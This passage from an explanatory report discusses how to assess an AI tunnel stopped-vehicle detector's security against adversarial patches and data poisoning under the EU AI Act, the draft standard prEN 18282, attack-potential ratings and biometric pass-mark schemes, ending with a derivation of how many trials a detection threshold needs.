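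For the tunnel's detector, laboratories would need to share a definition of a successful attack, such as "the system raises no alarm within 60 seconds in at least half of 20 stops". Otherwise, one laboratory might rate the effort of making a patch that works in a single image, while another might rate the effort of making one that keeps the barriers open. The laboratories would also need a dated list of attack code that every attacker is assumed to have, and a body to maintain it, as smartcard certification bodies do when they decide that an attack is mature.

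Evaluators should base ratings of time and expertise on records where possible. A rating of "Expert, up to one month" leaves a lot to judgement, whereas a log of working days, computing hours, printed patterns and test stops lets another laboratory repeat the attack or challenge the rating. Testers should record what they knew separately from what an attacker would need to know. Some estimates will remain, because ENISA expects evaluators to spend no more than about three months attacking a smartcard, and any longer attack time has to be extrapolated. Developers can challenge the calculation, and if they and the laboratory cannot agree, the certification body decides.

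The most direct check would be to send the same detector to several laboratories, without sharing results between them, and publish the spread. If their totals for the first discovery ranged from 13 to 22, the bands would mean little for this type of product. If the totals differed by only a point or two, an assessor could rely on a rating well away from a band boundary.

An international method may follow. The *WG 3 Liaison Statement to CCUF* (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3, 2026), from a standards working group that deals with the Common Criteria, lists two new projects. ISO/IEC 25959 is to apply attack potential to deep learning, and ISO/IEC 26160 is to extend the evaluation standards to AI functions. Until such a method is available, the tunnel's developer could have two laboratories rate the patch attack independently and include both score sheets in the assurance case.

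## Article 15 of the EU AI Act and the draft standard prEN 18282

An attack potential rating shows the tunnel's developer how much effort an attack takes. No general law requires such a rating, but the EU's AI Act of 2024 does require security. Its main technical duties fall on the providers of "high-risk" systems, and Annex III puts safety components for managing road traffic in that category. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, clarifies that the provider must intend a safety component to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, so software that only smooths the flow of traffic would not count. The tunnel's detector is very probably high-risk, because it closes the tunnel to prevent collisions. In the Act's terms, the developer is the provider and the road operator is the deployer.

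Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must show in a conformity assessment that the system meets requirements ranging from risk management to human oversight. Of these, Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, bears most directly on the printed patch and the contaminated images.

### The five paragraphs

Paragraph 1, as reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and consistent performance throughout the system's life. If the road operator replaces the cameras after three years, patch trials with the old cameras no longer show that the system meets the consistency requirement.

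The first half contains no number. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns Article 15 into a checklist of questions for the provider, including what numerical threshold corresponds to the appropriate level of robustness and which indicators it used to assess cybersecurity. These are the right questions, but the provider has to set the threshold and choose the indicators itself.

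Paragraph 2 requires the Commission to "encourage, as appropriate" the development of benchmarks and ways of measuring accuracy, robustness and "any other relevant performance metrics". It doesn't mention cybersecurity by name. Because the Act treats an adversarial patch as a cybersecurity matter, a future benchmark could cover fog and glare in great detail and leave patches out.

Paragraph 3 requires providers to declare the system's level of accuracy in the instructions for use. Article 13 also requires the instructions to give the levels of robustness and cybersecurity that the provider has tested. The road operator should therefore receive the results of the patch trials along with the miss rate for ordinary vehicles.

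Paragraph 4 requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. The provider may use backups to achieve this, such as a radar for the tunnel system. The paragraph also covers systems that keep learning in use, whose outputs can distort their later inputs. For example, if the tunnel system saved and learned from only the footage in which it had detected a vehicle, its new training data would leave out the vehicles it had missed.

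Paragraph 5 matters most for the tunnel's security case. It requires high-risk systems to be resilient when "unauthorised third parties" try to exploit vulnerabilities in order to change what a system outputs, how well it performs or how people use it. The technical solutions must suit the circumstances and the risks. Where appropriate, they must include measures against data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and "model flaws". The contaminated images are data poisoning, and a contaminated pre-trained network would be model poisoning. The printed patch is an adversarial example, which the Act also calls model evasion.

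Because the law names these attacks, a provider can't plausibly argue that firewalls and passwords are enough. The phrase "where appropriate" leaves some room for argument, but it would be hard to justify having no measures against adversarial patches in a system that relies only on cameras to detect the road.

A dishonest image supplier is probably an "unauthorised third party", since nobody authorised the contamination. But the wording fits an outsider better, because the developer has authorised the supplier to deliver images. It fits the developer's own staff even less well, although they could do the same damage.

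*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) interprets Article 15 as a duty concerning how a system behaves when someone interferes with it, rather than a duty to protect the model from theft. That is mostly right, and it suits the tunnel, where the main concern is whether the barriers come down. But the developer can't ignore theft, because paragraph 5 also lists confidentiality attacks, and a stolen copy of the network would help an attacker design an adversarial patch.

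### One pattern under two paragraphs

*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) analyses how Article 15 of the Act separates robustness, in paragraph 4, from cybersecurity, in paragraph 5. Roughly, paragraph 4 covers accidents and paragraph 5 covers attacks.

The split is awkward for machine learning because the same weakness can fall under paragraph 4 or paragraph 5, depending on intent. If a haulier paints an advertisement on its lorries that happens to make the tunnel's network overlook them, that is a problem under paragraph 4. If someone notices and prints the same advertisement on a sheet to hide a stopped van, it becomes a problem under paragraph 5.

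The required level of resilience also seems to differ between paragraphs 4 and 5. Nolte and colleagues note that paragraph 4 says "as resilient as possible", while paragraph 5 says only "resilient". Taken literally, this wording requires a provider to do its best against errors and faults but to succeed against attacks. Lawmakers are very unlikely to have meant that, since no known method makes a network resist every attack, and paragraphs 1 and 5 both refer to what is "appropriate". Still, a provider can't tell from the wording whether one duty is stricter than the other.

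The term "robustness" is used inconsistently. Researchers call resistance to evasion "adversarial robustness", but the Act treats it as cybersecurity. *Regulating AI Agents* uses "robustness" for a system's ability to keep working despite deliberate attempts to subvert it. ISO/IEC 24029-1 defines it as covering "any circumstances", which includes both faults and attacks. A laboratory's "robustness report" might therefore be evidence for paragraph 4, paragraph 5 or both, so the tunnel's developer should name the paragraph in the claim.

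Nolte and colleagues identify three further difficulties:

- **The Cybersecurity Act.** This EU law of 2019 uses a wider definition of cybersecurity. It counts any potential "circumstance, event or action" that could harm a system as a cyber threat, so a burst pipe above the tunnel's servers would qualify without any attacker. Under the AI Act, the pipe belongs in paragraph 4.
- **"Model flaws".** The Act does not define the term, and it sits oddly in a list of attacks. A network that overlooks white vans because it saw too few of them in training has a flaw, but nobody has attacked it.
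- **Organisational measures.** Paragraph 4 requires "technical and organisational measures", whereas paragraph 5 mentions only technical solutions. Against the image supplier, the best defences are probably a contract, dated records and rules about who may change the data, and these are largely organisational.

The last of these gaps is manageable for a provider, because other articles require data governance and a quality management system. The vagueness about the required level is harder to work around. *Lost in Vagueness* finds that the definition of robustness and the provisions on it are still not specific enough, despite the work on standards meant to make them concrete.

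### From a Commission request to a presumption of conformity

EU product laws often state a broad requirement and leave the technical detail to standards. A harmonised standard for the AI Act goes through these steps:

1. The Commission sends a request to the European standards organisations. The one for the AI Act, M/593, went to CEN and CENELEC, which bring together the national standards bodies of 34 countries. As ETSI points out, a standards body cannot simply decide to publish a harmonised standard.
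2. A committee writes a draft. CEN and CENELEC gave the work to a joint committee, JTC 21, whose Working Group 5 handles cybersecurity. The project for prEN 18282 began in October 2024.
3. The draft goes to public enquiry. In a post about another JTC 21 draft, adamleonsmith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, explains that countries have 12 weeks to vote and comment. Seventeen partner and liaison organisations, including the European Trade Union Confederation, can comment too.
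4. The committee works through the comments and puts the text to a formal vote. If it passes, every member has to adopt it as a national standard.
5. The Commission decides whether to cite the standard in the Official Journal. Once it does, a system that meets the standard benefits from the presumption of conformity.

A text can complete the first four steps and still give no presumption of conformity. This is easy to miss because by then it is a European Standard with an EN number, and national bodies are selling it. CEN's catalogue entry for prEN 18282, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), links the draft to the AI Act but marks it "Not Harmonized". In a note to its catalogue entry, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the Serbian standards body ISS explains that a standard without the word "harmonized" beside the law's name is not cited in the Official Journal.

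The presumption also covers only the requirements that the standard covers. The draft prEN 18282 is intended to support Article 15(5), and its Annex ZA relates it to the requirements of the Act that it is meant to cover. JTC 21 is dealing with robustness in a separate standard, so a provider that follows prEN 18282 would have to show separately that its detector works despite soot, power cuts and painted lorries.

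### What a provider does without a cited standard

Harmonised standards are voluntary, and the duties in Article 15 will apply whether or not one exists. Without one, the provider has to show directly that it meets those duties. The Act requires technical documentation, in which a provider that has not applied harmonised standards must describe in detail the solutions it adopted instead and list any other relevant standards it used. The tunnel's developer could list EN 304 223 and ISO/IEC 24029, and the assurance case would be a natural way to organise the description.

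Providers carry out the conformity assessment themselves for most systems in Annex III, including those for road traffic. According to the European Parliament and Council, outside assessment bodies currently have a role within Annex III only for biometric systems. A national authority can ask for the tunnel's documents later, but it doesn't have to approve them before the system goes into use. An independent assessor is more valuable because the law doesn't provide for one.

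There are other routes to a presumption of conformity. The Commission may adopt "common specifications" when standards are late. Under Article 42(2) of the Act, which Nolte and colleagues discuss, a certificate issued under the Cybersecurity Act also creates a presumption if the Official Journal lists the scheme, but only for the Article 15 requirements that the certificate covers. A certificate based on attack potential could in principle help the tunnel's developer gain this presumption, once evaluators have a method for neural networks.

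The third route is the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on products with digital elements. The European Parliament and Council confirm that a high-risk AI system that meets that law's essential requirements counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, but only to the extent that the declaration of conformity covers them. If the declaration for the tunnel's camera unit deals only with encryption, access and software updates, it does not cover a printed patch.

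The Act's high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus moved the date to 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III, such as the tunnel's detector, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices. The European Parliament and Council cite the late standards and delays in setting up national authorities as reasons for the change.

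Another rule could postpone the duties further. If at least one unit of a model is lawfully on the market before the relevant date, the provider may keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as its design does not change significantly. A developer that installs its detector in one tunnel in November 2027 could therefore install it in twenty more in 2028. (The Act has a separate deadline for systems intended for public authorities, which may include road operators.) The recital leaves open whether retraining the network counts as a significant change. If it does, a developer that learns of an adversarial patch that fools its detector has a legal reason not to retrain the network, contrary to the purpose of Article 15.

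### The draft from the outside

The enquiry draft of prEN 18282, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), dates from May 2026. Its free preview contains the introduction, the scope, part of the definitions and the full contents list. The requirements (clauses 5 to 12) are in the paid text, which the German standards body DIN sells from €149.80. The contents list shows which subjects the draft covers and in what order, but not what a provider has to do about them.

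The clauses follow a sensible order. Clause 5 sets up a framework that relates threats, vulnerabilities and measures, and the later clauses guide the provider from the system's situation to its records. The entries in the right-hand column of this table are ones the tunnel's developer might make, not requirements from the draft.

| Clause | Subject | Possible entry for the tunnel |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Relevant circumstances | Anyone can stop a vehicle in view of the cameras; an outside company supplies images |
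| 7 | Vulnerabilities | A printed pattern can change the network's output; the network learns from data the developer did not collect |
| 8 | Threats | Someone parks a patched vehicle; someone contaminates the images |
| 9 | Relevant risks | The tunnel stays open and a driver hits the vehicle |
| 10 | Measures | Adversarial training, a radar, dated records of images |
| 11 | Verification and testing | Patch trials; a rehearsal with deliberately contaminated images |
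| 12 | Documentation | The links between all of these |

Clauses 7 and 8 each have a heading about links to the other parts of the chain. Such links would be useful to anyone writing an assurance case, because they would reveal any threat with no measure and any measure with no test. A complete chain does not prove that the measures work. It serves much the same purpose as the table of NIST attack classes, except that the developer also has to relate each threat to this particular tunnel.

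CEN-CENELEC define cybersecurity risk as a combination of the size of a loss or disruption and the probability of the incident, so the developer would again have to estimate a likelihood. A note to the definition associates this risk with harm "to an organization", but in the tunnel, drivers would suffer the worst harm. The introduction mentions harm to safety, health and fundamental rights, so the drafters have people in mind. However, a provider that worked from the note alone could put its own losses first.

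The Act requires technical solutions that suit "the relevant circumstances". CEN-CENELEC define circumstances as specific, short-term conditions, and use "environment" for long-term factors. By that definition, a broken lamp in the tunnel is a circumstance, and the position of the cameras is part of the environment. The word seems to have a broader meaning in the headings of clause 6, since these include the operational context and the system's assets. A developer should describe both kinds of condition in the assurance case, whichever label is correct.

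### Prevent, detect, respond, resolve, control

In clause 10, the drafters take the five verbs of Article 15(5) and apply them in turn to data poisoning, model poisoning, evasion, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. A separate heading covers generative AI. The preview defines two of the five terms. To "detect" is to identify an attack or an attempted attack, during training or in use. A "control" limits, contains or manages the consequences over time, and can be technical or organisational. With the ordinary meanings of the other three, the tunnel's developer might fill in the scheme like this:

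| | Contaminated images | Printed patch |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent | Restrict who can alter the images; photograph some vehicles in the tunnel itself | Adversarial training |
| Detect | Search the data for outliers; check miss rates for each kind of vehicle | Compare the cameras with a radar |
| Respond | Stop using the network and put staff on watch | Close the tunnel by hand |
| Resolve | Retrain from clean images | Retrain with the new pattern |
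| Control | Keep a second detector that learned from other data | Keep the radar able to close the tunnel alone |

The scheme's advantage is that it also covers attacks that prevention fails to stop. The NIST taxonomy and ETSI's survey give good reasons to expect some attacks to get past any defence in the network, and a developer who has filled in only the first row has no plan for them. Most of the other rows need people as well as software. The draft's scope includes "organizational and technical solutions", which partly addresses the gap that Nolte and colleagues found in paragraph 5. But the annex on organisational controls is informative and its title describes them as "recommended", so a provider could apparently meet the standard without adopting them.

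Five filled cells are still weak evidence that the system is protected against any one attack. For example, comparing the cameras with a radar might catch every patched vehicle or hardly any, depending on how well the radar detects a stationary van among metal fittings.

### Tests and the definition of an attack

Clause 11 has headings for poisoning resistance testing, adversarial testing, confidentiality testing, testing for exploitation of the model, and red-team testing. The heading on poisoning is welcome because the draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3 does not mention poisoning. Under adversarial testing there are headings for identifying the relevant attacks, for designing and running the test, and for "attacker knowledge assumptions". The ISO/IEC draft leaves that last choice to testers. The heading does not show whether a provider must assume that the attacker knows the network and its defences,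 or may choose any assumption and write it down. For the tunnel, the assumption could determine whether a patch works.

Clause 11 runs from page 36 to page 39. That is enough space to tell a provider what a test has to consider, but hardly enough to explain how to run patch trials on a road. The drafters promise objective criteria for judging solutions and include a short subclause on acceptance criteria.

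Definitions will affect what gets tested. CEN-CENELEC define an adversarial example as an input with "a small perturbation" compared with a typical one, such as an artificial noise pattern. A large printed patch fits this definition as badly as it fits the one in the ISO/IEC draft. The definition of model evasion is much wider and covers any attack that alters correct behaviour on specific inputs. This easily includes the patch and, taken literally, also includes a vehicle carrying a backdoor trigger. The tunnel's developer should use "model evasion" in the threat analysis, because otherwise somebody may later argue that large patches were never in scope.

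The definition of data poisoning in prEN 18282 comes from a draft of ISO/IEC 27090, an international guidance document on security threats to AI systems. In the ISO/IEC draft, the attacker manipulates training data "to affect" the system's behaviour, which describes a purpose. JTC 21 changed this to "affecting", which describes a result. If the developer finds 50 contaminated images that made no difference to the network, they clearly count as an attack under the ISO/IEC wording but might not under the European wording. The European definition also covers data the system uses while running, so it is broader than the Act, which refers to the training data set.

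### Alternatives and the absence of a guarantee

The introduction sets out four principles for applying the draft. Two of them limit what a developer can claim after following it.

Because some techniques are immature, Principle 3 lets a provider use another measure when a technique is "not reasonably attainable", provided it justifies the choice in the technical documentation. This is reasonable, because a rule that demanded formal proofs for every network would exclude almost every detector in use. But it means that two conforming tunnels may have different defences. One developer might use adversarial training, while another writes that its hardware cannot run the larger network this would need and adds a filter for suspicious patches instead. An assessor has to read the justification and can't treat the two as equivalent merely because both conform. If the provider assessed its own system,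 the assessor may be the first person outside the company to read that justification.

Under Principle 4, the draft "does not provide guarantees against all possible attacks". Its aim is proportionate mitigation, based on evidence and in line with the state of the art. No standard could truthfully offer more, and the tunnel's developer can cite this wording to a customer who treats conformity as proof of security. Because the state of the art changes, a measure that is adequate today may later become inadequate.

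### The neighbouring standards

prEN 18282 is not enough on its own to secure the tunnel. It excludes conventional cybersecurity, so the assumption that outsiders cannot reach the computers running the network needs support from elsewhere. It also contributes to the provider's risk management but does not replace it. Risk management is covered by a related draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), which went to enquiry in the same month.

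The draft has no normative references, so a provider can meet it without following any other standard. A certificate of conformity with prEN 18282 would therefore not show that the developer had used the tests in ISO/IEC 24029 or the guidance in ISO/IEC 27090. ISO/IEC 27090 has no legal effect of its own under the Act.

ETSI's standards have a weaker legal position than their content might suggest. In May 2025, ETSI published TR 104 065, a technical report that compares the Act, article by article, with ETSI's own work. It links seven of the 13 principles in TS 104 223 to Article 15, including the one that contains the duty to withstand adversarial attacks. It links the principle on protecting assets, which includes the duty to check and sanitise data, only to Articles 9 and 10, although Article 15 names data poisoning. A developer who used the report's table as a checklist for Article 15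 could therefore miss one of the duties most relevant to the image supplier.

ETSI suggests that its reports and specifications "may" meet Article 15, but adds that a link in its tables does not fully assure conformance with the Act. It also says it was not preparing harmonised standards for the Act at the time, though its experts can take part in JTC 21's meetings. ETSI did not develop EN 304 223 in response to the Commission's request, so the standard gives no presumption of conformity.

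### Since the enquiry

The enquiry on prEN 18282 opened on 7 May 2026, more than eight months later than CEN had scheduled, and DIN accepted comments until 15 July. The catalogue entries record the opening of the enquiry but not the result of the vote. The Lithuanian standards body lists the close of the enquiry and the formal vote as still to come.

CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* (2026), a draft on logging from the committee responsible for prEN 18282, went to enquiry on 28 May 2026, and its catalogue entry gives 30 May 2027 as the publication date. If prEN 18282 also takes about a year, it will appear in May 2027, nearly seven months before the duties for Annex III systems begin. That leaves the Commission fairly little time to decide whether to cite it. Another delay of eight months would push publication into January 2028, after those duties begin, and the tunnel's developer would have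 to comply without the standard.

In October 2026 the Commission proposed cutting the average time for making a standard from six years to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). The proposal would set clearer deadlines, clarify when the Commission can use common specifications, and allow interim outputs to support conformity. If adopted, the last change might let a provider rely on a text like prEN 18282 before it is finished.

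On 27 November 2026 the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026)). Transparency matters for assurance because prEN 18282 will help determine how much security is enough for drivers, who had no part in writing it.

### What the presumption is evidence for

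If the Commission cites EN 18282 in 2027 and the tunnel's developer follows it, the developer can support the claim that the detector meets the requirements of Article 15(5) that EN 18282 covers. The evidence would be the citation in the Official Journal, the edition of the standard, and records showing that the developer applied it, including the justification for any alternative measure. This is a legal claim, and an authority that disagrees would have to rebut the presumption of conformity.

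The claim that "a printed patch does not prevent detection" is about the network, and the citation is not evidence for it. As with a clean AIC4 report, every record may be in order when an attacker prints a patch that prevents detection. The claim is then false, but the developer may well have met its legal duty when it sold the system, because the duty is to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

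An assurance case should therefore keep the two claims in separate branches. In a single branch, the step from "EN 18282 applied" to "secure against patches" would have an obvious defeater, which the drafters state in Principle 4. The developer's test results under clause 11 can appear in both branches. In the legal branch, they show that the developer tested the network as the standard requires. In the security branch, an assessor has to look at what the testers tried and how often the network failed.

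The legal branch can still give some support to the top claim that the detector is "acceptably secure". The word "acceptably" needs justification from outside the company, and a cited standard would at least reflect a view of acceptable practice that national bodies had voted on and the Commission had reviewed. The support would be much stronger if the standard also specified how many patched vehicles the network may miss.

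## Why the standards set no pass mark for adversarial robustness

A pass mark for the tunnel would be an acceptance threshold, the measured value at which someone judges the system robust enough. "The detector misses at most 5 in 100 patched vehicles" contains one. None of the published documents gives such a figure for attacks on neural networks. In most of them, the drafters leave the decision to somebody else:

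| Document | Who decides what is enough |
|---|---|
| NIST AI 100-2 | The organisation using the system, because tolerable risk depends on the application |
| MITRE ATLAS | Nobody, since it only records attacks and countermeasures |
| ISO/IEC 24029-1 | The developer, sometimes with the approval of other stakeholders |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | The developer, who chooses the perturbation bound |
| ISO/IEC 24029-3 (draft) | The organisation, which has to justify its threshold in writing |
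| ETSI EN 304 223 | The developer and the operator, according to their appetite for risk |
| BSI AIC4 | The provider chooses the tests, and the customer decides whether the results are sufficient |
| Common Criteria | The scheme sets how much effort an attack must take, but no detection rate |
| AI Act, Article 15 | The provider, though a national authority can disagree |
| prEN 18282 (draft) | Unclear from the free preview |

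Common Criteria comes closest, but a detector can pass even if an expensive patch hides every vehicle.

### "Objective criteria" in prEN 18282

Two passages in prEN 18282 sound as if they set a pass mark. In the scope, CEN-CENELEC promise "objective criteria" for deciding whether a solution adequately achieves a given goal, and clause 11.9 is titled "Acceptance criteria".

The text of clause 11.9 is only in the paid draft. Its heading could fit a fixed detection rate, a duty on providers to set their own rate, or a list of records that must be complete, so it isn't evidence for any one of these. The contents list shows that the clause is short, because it shares page 39 with two other subclauses on testing and the start of clause 12. That leaves room for a single figure, but probably not for a table of rates for different kinds of system.

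The scope promises objective criteria, but a criterion can be objective without being numerical. For example, two assessors could check and agree on whether the testers knew how the patch filter works. The criteria also measure a solution against a goal, and the preview does not specify who sets that goal. If the provider does, it could meet an objective criterion by setting an easy goal.

A pass mark could also appear in the draft standards that support the AI Act. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) lists these drafts, including prEN 18229-2 on accuracy and robustness, which covers performance metrics and adversarial resilience. Another draft, prEN 18281, supports it with evaluation methods for computer vision. The tunnel's developer should check all three when they are final.

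### Why one number is hard to write

A pass mark needs a limit on what the attacker may change, and such limits do not carry over from one task to another. The limits researchers use for small photographs are too tight for a printed patch, and they have no meaning for a program that reads text, where an attacker swaps letters or words.

The difficulty remains even within a single field. *Lost in Vagueness*, by Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, compares two studies of networks that detect disease in medical images. Both studies used the same general type of network and measured how much worse it became at telling diseased from healthy cases. The first, on kidney cancer, tested the network against six attack methods at three strengths each. The second, on tuberculosis, trained the network on X-rays from a Chinese hospital and tested it on American ones. A rule such as "performance may fall by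 at most 5 points" could apply to both, but it would require resistance to an attacker in the first study and steady performance on unfamiliar patients in the second.

The score also depends on which attack the tester uses. Croce and Hein, cited in Talluri's *AUTO-ART* (2026), retested more than 50 defended models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. They found lower robustness in all but one case, often by more than 10 percentage points. If the pass mark were 60 per cent, a model that scored 65 per cent in its developer's own tests could easily fail under AutoAttack.

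Gradient masking is one cause of inflated scores. Many attacks use the network's gradients, which indicate how a small change to each pixel would affect the output. Some training methods make the gradients uninformative, so these attacks fail even though images that fool the network still exist. A tester who saw only the failed attack would wrongly record the network as robust.

A standard with a pass mark of 60 per cent would also have to specify whether the mark applied to average or worst-case robustness. Talluri tested leading models against several types of change and found a gap of 23.5 points between the two.

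If a standard specified a fixed set of attacks, stronger attacks would later make its scores obsolete. According to Talluri, a later attack beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models, and new attacks can reverse the ranking of models on a leaderboard. A defence called diffusion purification, which adds noise to an image and uses a generative model to clean it, looked strong until researchers calculated its gradients correctly. Tamponi and colleagues warn that a benchmark can become obsolete within months, and a standard usually takes years to write or revise.

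Finally, the harm people will tolerate varies. Tamponi and colleagues give the example of a video filter for children, which should block some harmless videos to avoid showing a harmful one. A shop looking for thieves may likewise put up with false alarms. In the tunnel, missing a vehicle just beyond a bend is worse than missing one on a straight stretch with slow traffic.

*Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) therefore starts from what counts as failure for the system's mission. "The system should be safe" is too general to test. For a door with a face reader, the objective might be that no unauthorised person gets in by manipulating the input. For the tunnel, it might be that the barriers close within 60 seconds of a vehicle stopping. The drafters of a standard that covers both chatbots and barriers can't write such an objective for every system.

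These are good reasons not to set a single pass mark for all neural networks, but they are much weaker for stopped-vehicle detectors in road tunnels, where the task, the harm and the likely attacks are fairly well defined.

### What is lost without a number

Customers can no longer compare products. Owotogbe and colleagues point out that evaluations differ in attacks, severity, datasets, metrics and acceptance criteria. Suppose the road operator receives two bids. One detector found 95 of 100 vehicles carrying patches copied from research papers, and the other found 80 of 100 carrying patches optimised against that detector. The second may well be more robust, but the operator can't tell from the figures.

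Without a pass mark, authorities have a harder time enforcing the law. Owotogbe and colleagues note that a provider who breaches its duties under the AI Act risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. If a detector misses 60 of 100 patched vehicles, an authority has to argue that this is not an "appropriate level" of cybersecurity. The provider can reply that it set its own threshold at 40 detections and met it.

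Compliance checklists show how much is left to the provider. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) translates the Act's duties into checks. The one method it lists for robustness to attacks is to examine whether the provider conducts adversarial testing to find vulnerabilities. A detector that failed every test could satisfy this check as written, although the paper does not present its list as exhaustive.

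*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, by Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, contains a more demanding recruitment checklist. Providers give numerical thresholds for robustness and cybersecurity, and explain which alternatives they considered, what risks the chosen thresholds bring and whether they will remain suitable in real use. An assessor can challenge these answers, which is a clear improvement on having no number. But two developers could give equally neat justifications for very different thresholds, such as 60 and 95 detections in 100.

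Tamponi and colleagues object that this leaves room for arbitrary choice. They argue that the Commission asked for more, since its standardisation request calls for concrete, verifiable specifications and allows them for particular sectors and uses. They propose keeping general standards for shared principles and vocabulary and adding standards for each domain. A domain standard would identify the relevant risks at each stage of a system's life, list the changes the system may face, and help providers choose tests and thresholds.

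Because standards become outdated, the European standards organisations would also maintain an online repository of recommended practices and benchmarks, where providers could propose new methods and share their experience. The repository would also cover regulatory sandboxes, in which an authority supervises tests under realistic conditions.

For the tunnel, a domain standard could define the patch sizes, distances and lighting, while the repository listed current attack methods. This would address most of the technical reasons for setting no pass mark. Somebody would still have to decide how many misses are tolerable, and Tamponi and colleagues do not propose a figure. Providers' contributions would also need scrutiny, since a provider has an interest in recommending tests that its own products pass.

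### Pass marks for fake fingers and masks

Biometrics offers a test of the claim that nobody can set thresholds for attacks on learned systems. Face and fingerprint readers have to cope with masks, photographs and silicone fingers. The testing standard is ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection — Part 3* (2023). It groups fakes into "species", each made by a common method, and defines error rates for them:

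- **APCER** is the share of attacks with one species that the fake detector classifies as genuine.
- **BPCER** is the share of genuine attempts that the detector classifies as attacks.
- **IAPAR** is the share of impostor attacks with one species that the complete system accepts.
- **RIAPAR**, new in the 2023 edition, adds IAPAR to the share of genuine users whom the system rejects.

The last measure, RIAPAR, shows when a system looks secure only because it rejects everybody. A reader that does this has an IAPAR of zero but a RIAPAR of 100 per cent. Similarly, a system at the tunnel that always keeps the barriers down never misses a patched vehicle.

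The ISO/IEC standard sets rules for the evaluation and leaves others to set the pass mark. Its introduction warns, much as the research on neural networks does, that error rates for one set of fakes may not apply to another, that a more skilled tester may get different results, and that a second laboratory may not be able to reproduce the first one's results.

ISO/IEC also show why an average can mislead. In their example, testers try ten species on two systems. System 1 detects every attack with nine species and none with the tenth, so it detects 90 per cent overall. System 2 detects 85 per cent of attacks with each species. System 1 has the better average but is less secure, because an attacker who discovers the tenth species will always get in.

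Even so, the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops alternatives to passwords, has set pass marks. Under FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025), an accredited laboratory tests each product with 14 species and 15 people. These are the highest permitted values of IAPAR:

| Product and level | For each species | Across all species |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric part of a login device, levels 1 and 1+ | 15% | No limit |
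| Biometric part of a login device, levels 2 and 2+ | 7% | No limit |
| Face check for remote identity verification | 7% | Below 4% |

With a limit for each species, System 1 would fail on the tenth species despite its good average. Vendors also can't pass by rejecting everybody, because they have to fix the product's sensitivity before the tests, and at that same setting it may wrongly reject at most 5 or 7 per cent of genuine users, depending on the level.

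The figures are conventions, and they have changed. In early 2018, a draft required less than 20 per cent for most species and less than 50 per cent for all. The FIDO Alliance changed the limit to 7 per cent in 2020, then added the 15 per cent level in 2021. The tests have included deepfake videos since 2023. ISO/IEC also broadened testing in its standard for mobile devices, raising the recommended minimum from three species to six.

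Several conditions make these pass marks workable. Every product does nearly the same job, which is to decide whether the right living person is present. The attacks happen at the sensor, so a laboratory can build a manageable set of fakes. One organisation maintains the rules and accredits the laboratories, so it can update the attacks and the pass marks.

An attacker's overall chance of success also depends on the limit on attempts. A face check may allow at most five tries. If each had a 7 per cent chance of success and the tries were independent, an attacker would have about a 30 per cent chance of getting in (1 − 0.93^5). The pass mark is tolerable only alongside other safeguards, such as checks on the identity document.

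FIDO has no pass mark for injection attacks, in which someone bypasses the camera and feeds a false video straight into the system. Instead, the vendor must document its protections, and the laboratory checks the documentation. The scheme thus relies on documentation for attacks outside the list of species, much like ETSI's provisions.

Biometrics shows that thresholds are possible when the task is well defined and somebody keeps the list of attacks up to date. A similar scheme looks feasible for road tunnels. An optimised patch differs from a silicone finger in that its pattern depends on the network under attack, but a species of attack can be defined by how it is produced. A usable definition would be "patterns that this published code produces after 100 hours of computing against the network being tested".

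### A threshold for the tunnel

Without such a scheme, the tunnel's developer has to derive a threshold from the harm. Suppose the operator expects two attempts a year with a printed patch and tolerates an average of one success per century. A success means that a patched vehicle stops and the system raises no alarm within 60 seconds. With 200 attempts in a century, each attempt may succeed with a probability *p* of at most

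1 / (2 × 100) = 0.005

The goal of at most 5 misses in 100, which seemed reasonable earlier, would allow 10 successful attacks per century. FIDO's limit of 7 per cent would allow 14.

To test whether the detector meets the threshold, the developer runs *n* independent trials and hopes for no successful attack. If *p* were exactly 0.005, the probability of seeing no success would be 0.995^*n*. The developer needs this to be no more than 0.05, which gives

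*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.995 ≈ 597.6

So 598 trials without a success support the claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that *p* is at most 0.005. To allow one success, the developer has to plan for 947 trials. At ten minutes per stop and six hours per night, 598 trials would close the tunnel for 17 nights, which is expensive but not absurd for a system meant to protect lives.

The inputs to the calculation need as much evidence as the trial results. The operator has to estimate the rate of attempts, and at ten a year the threshold would fall to 0.001 and the number of trials would rise to 2,995. A road authority, not the developer, should set the tolerated harm. The wording matters because an average of one success per century still leaves a 63 per cent chance of at least one in that century. If the authority wanted that chance to be no more than 5 per cent, then at the original rate of attempts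 *p* could be at most about 0.00026, and the developer would need nearly 11,700 trials.

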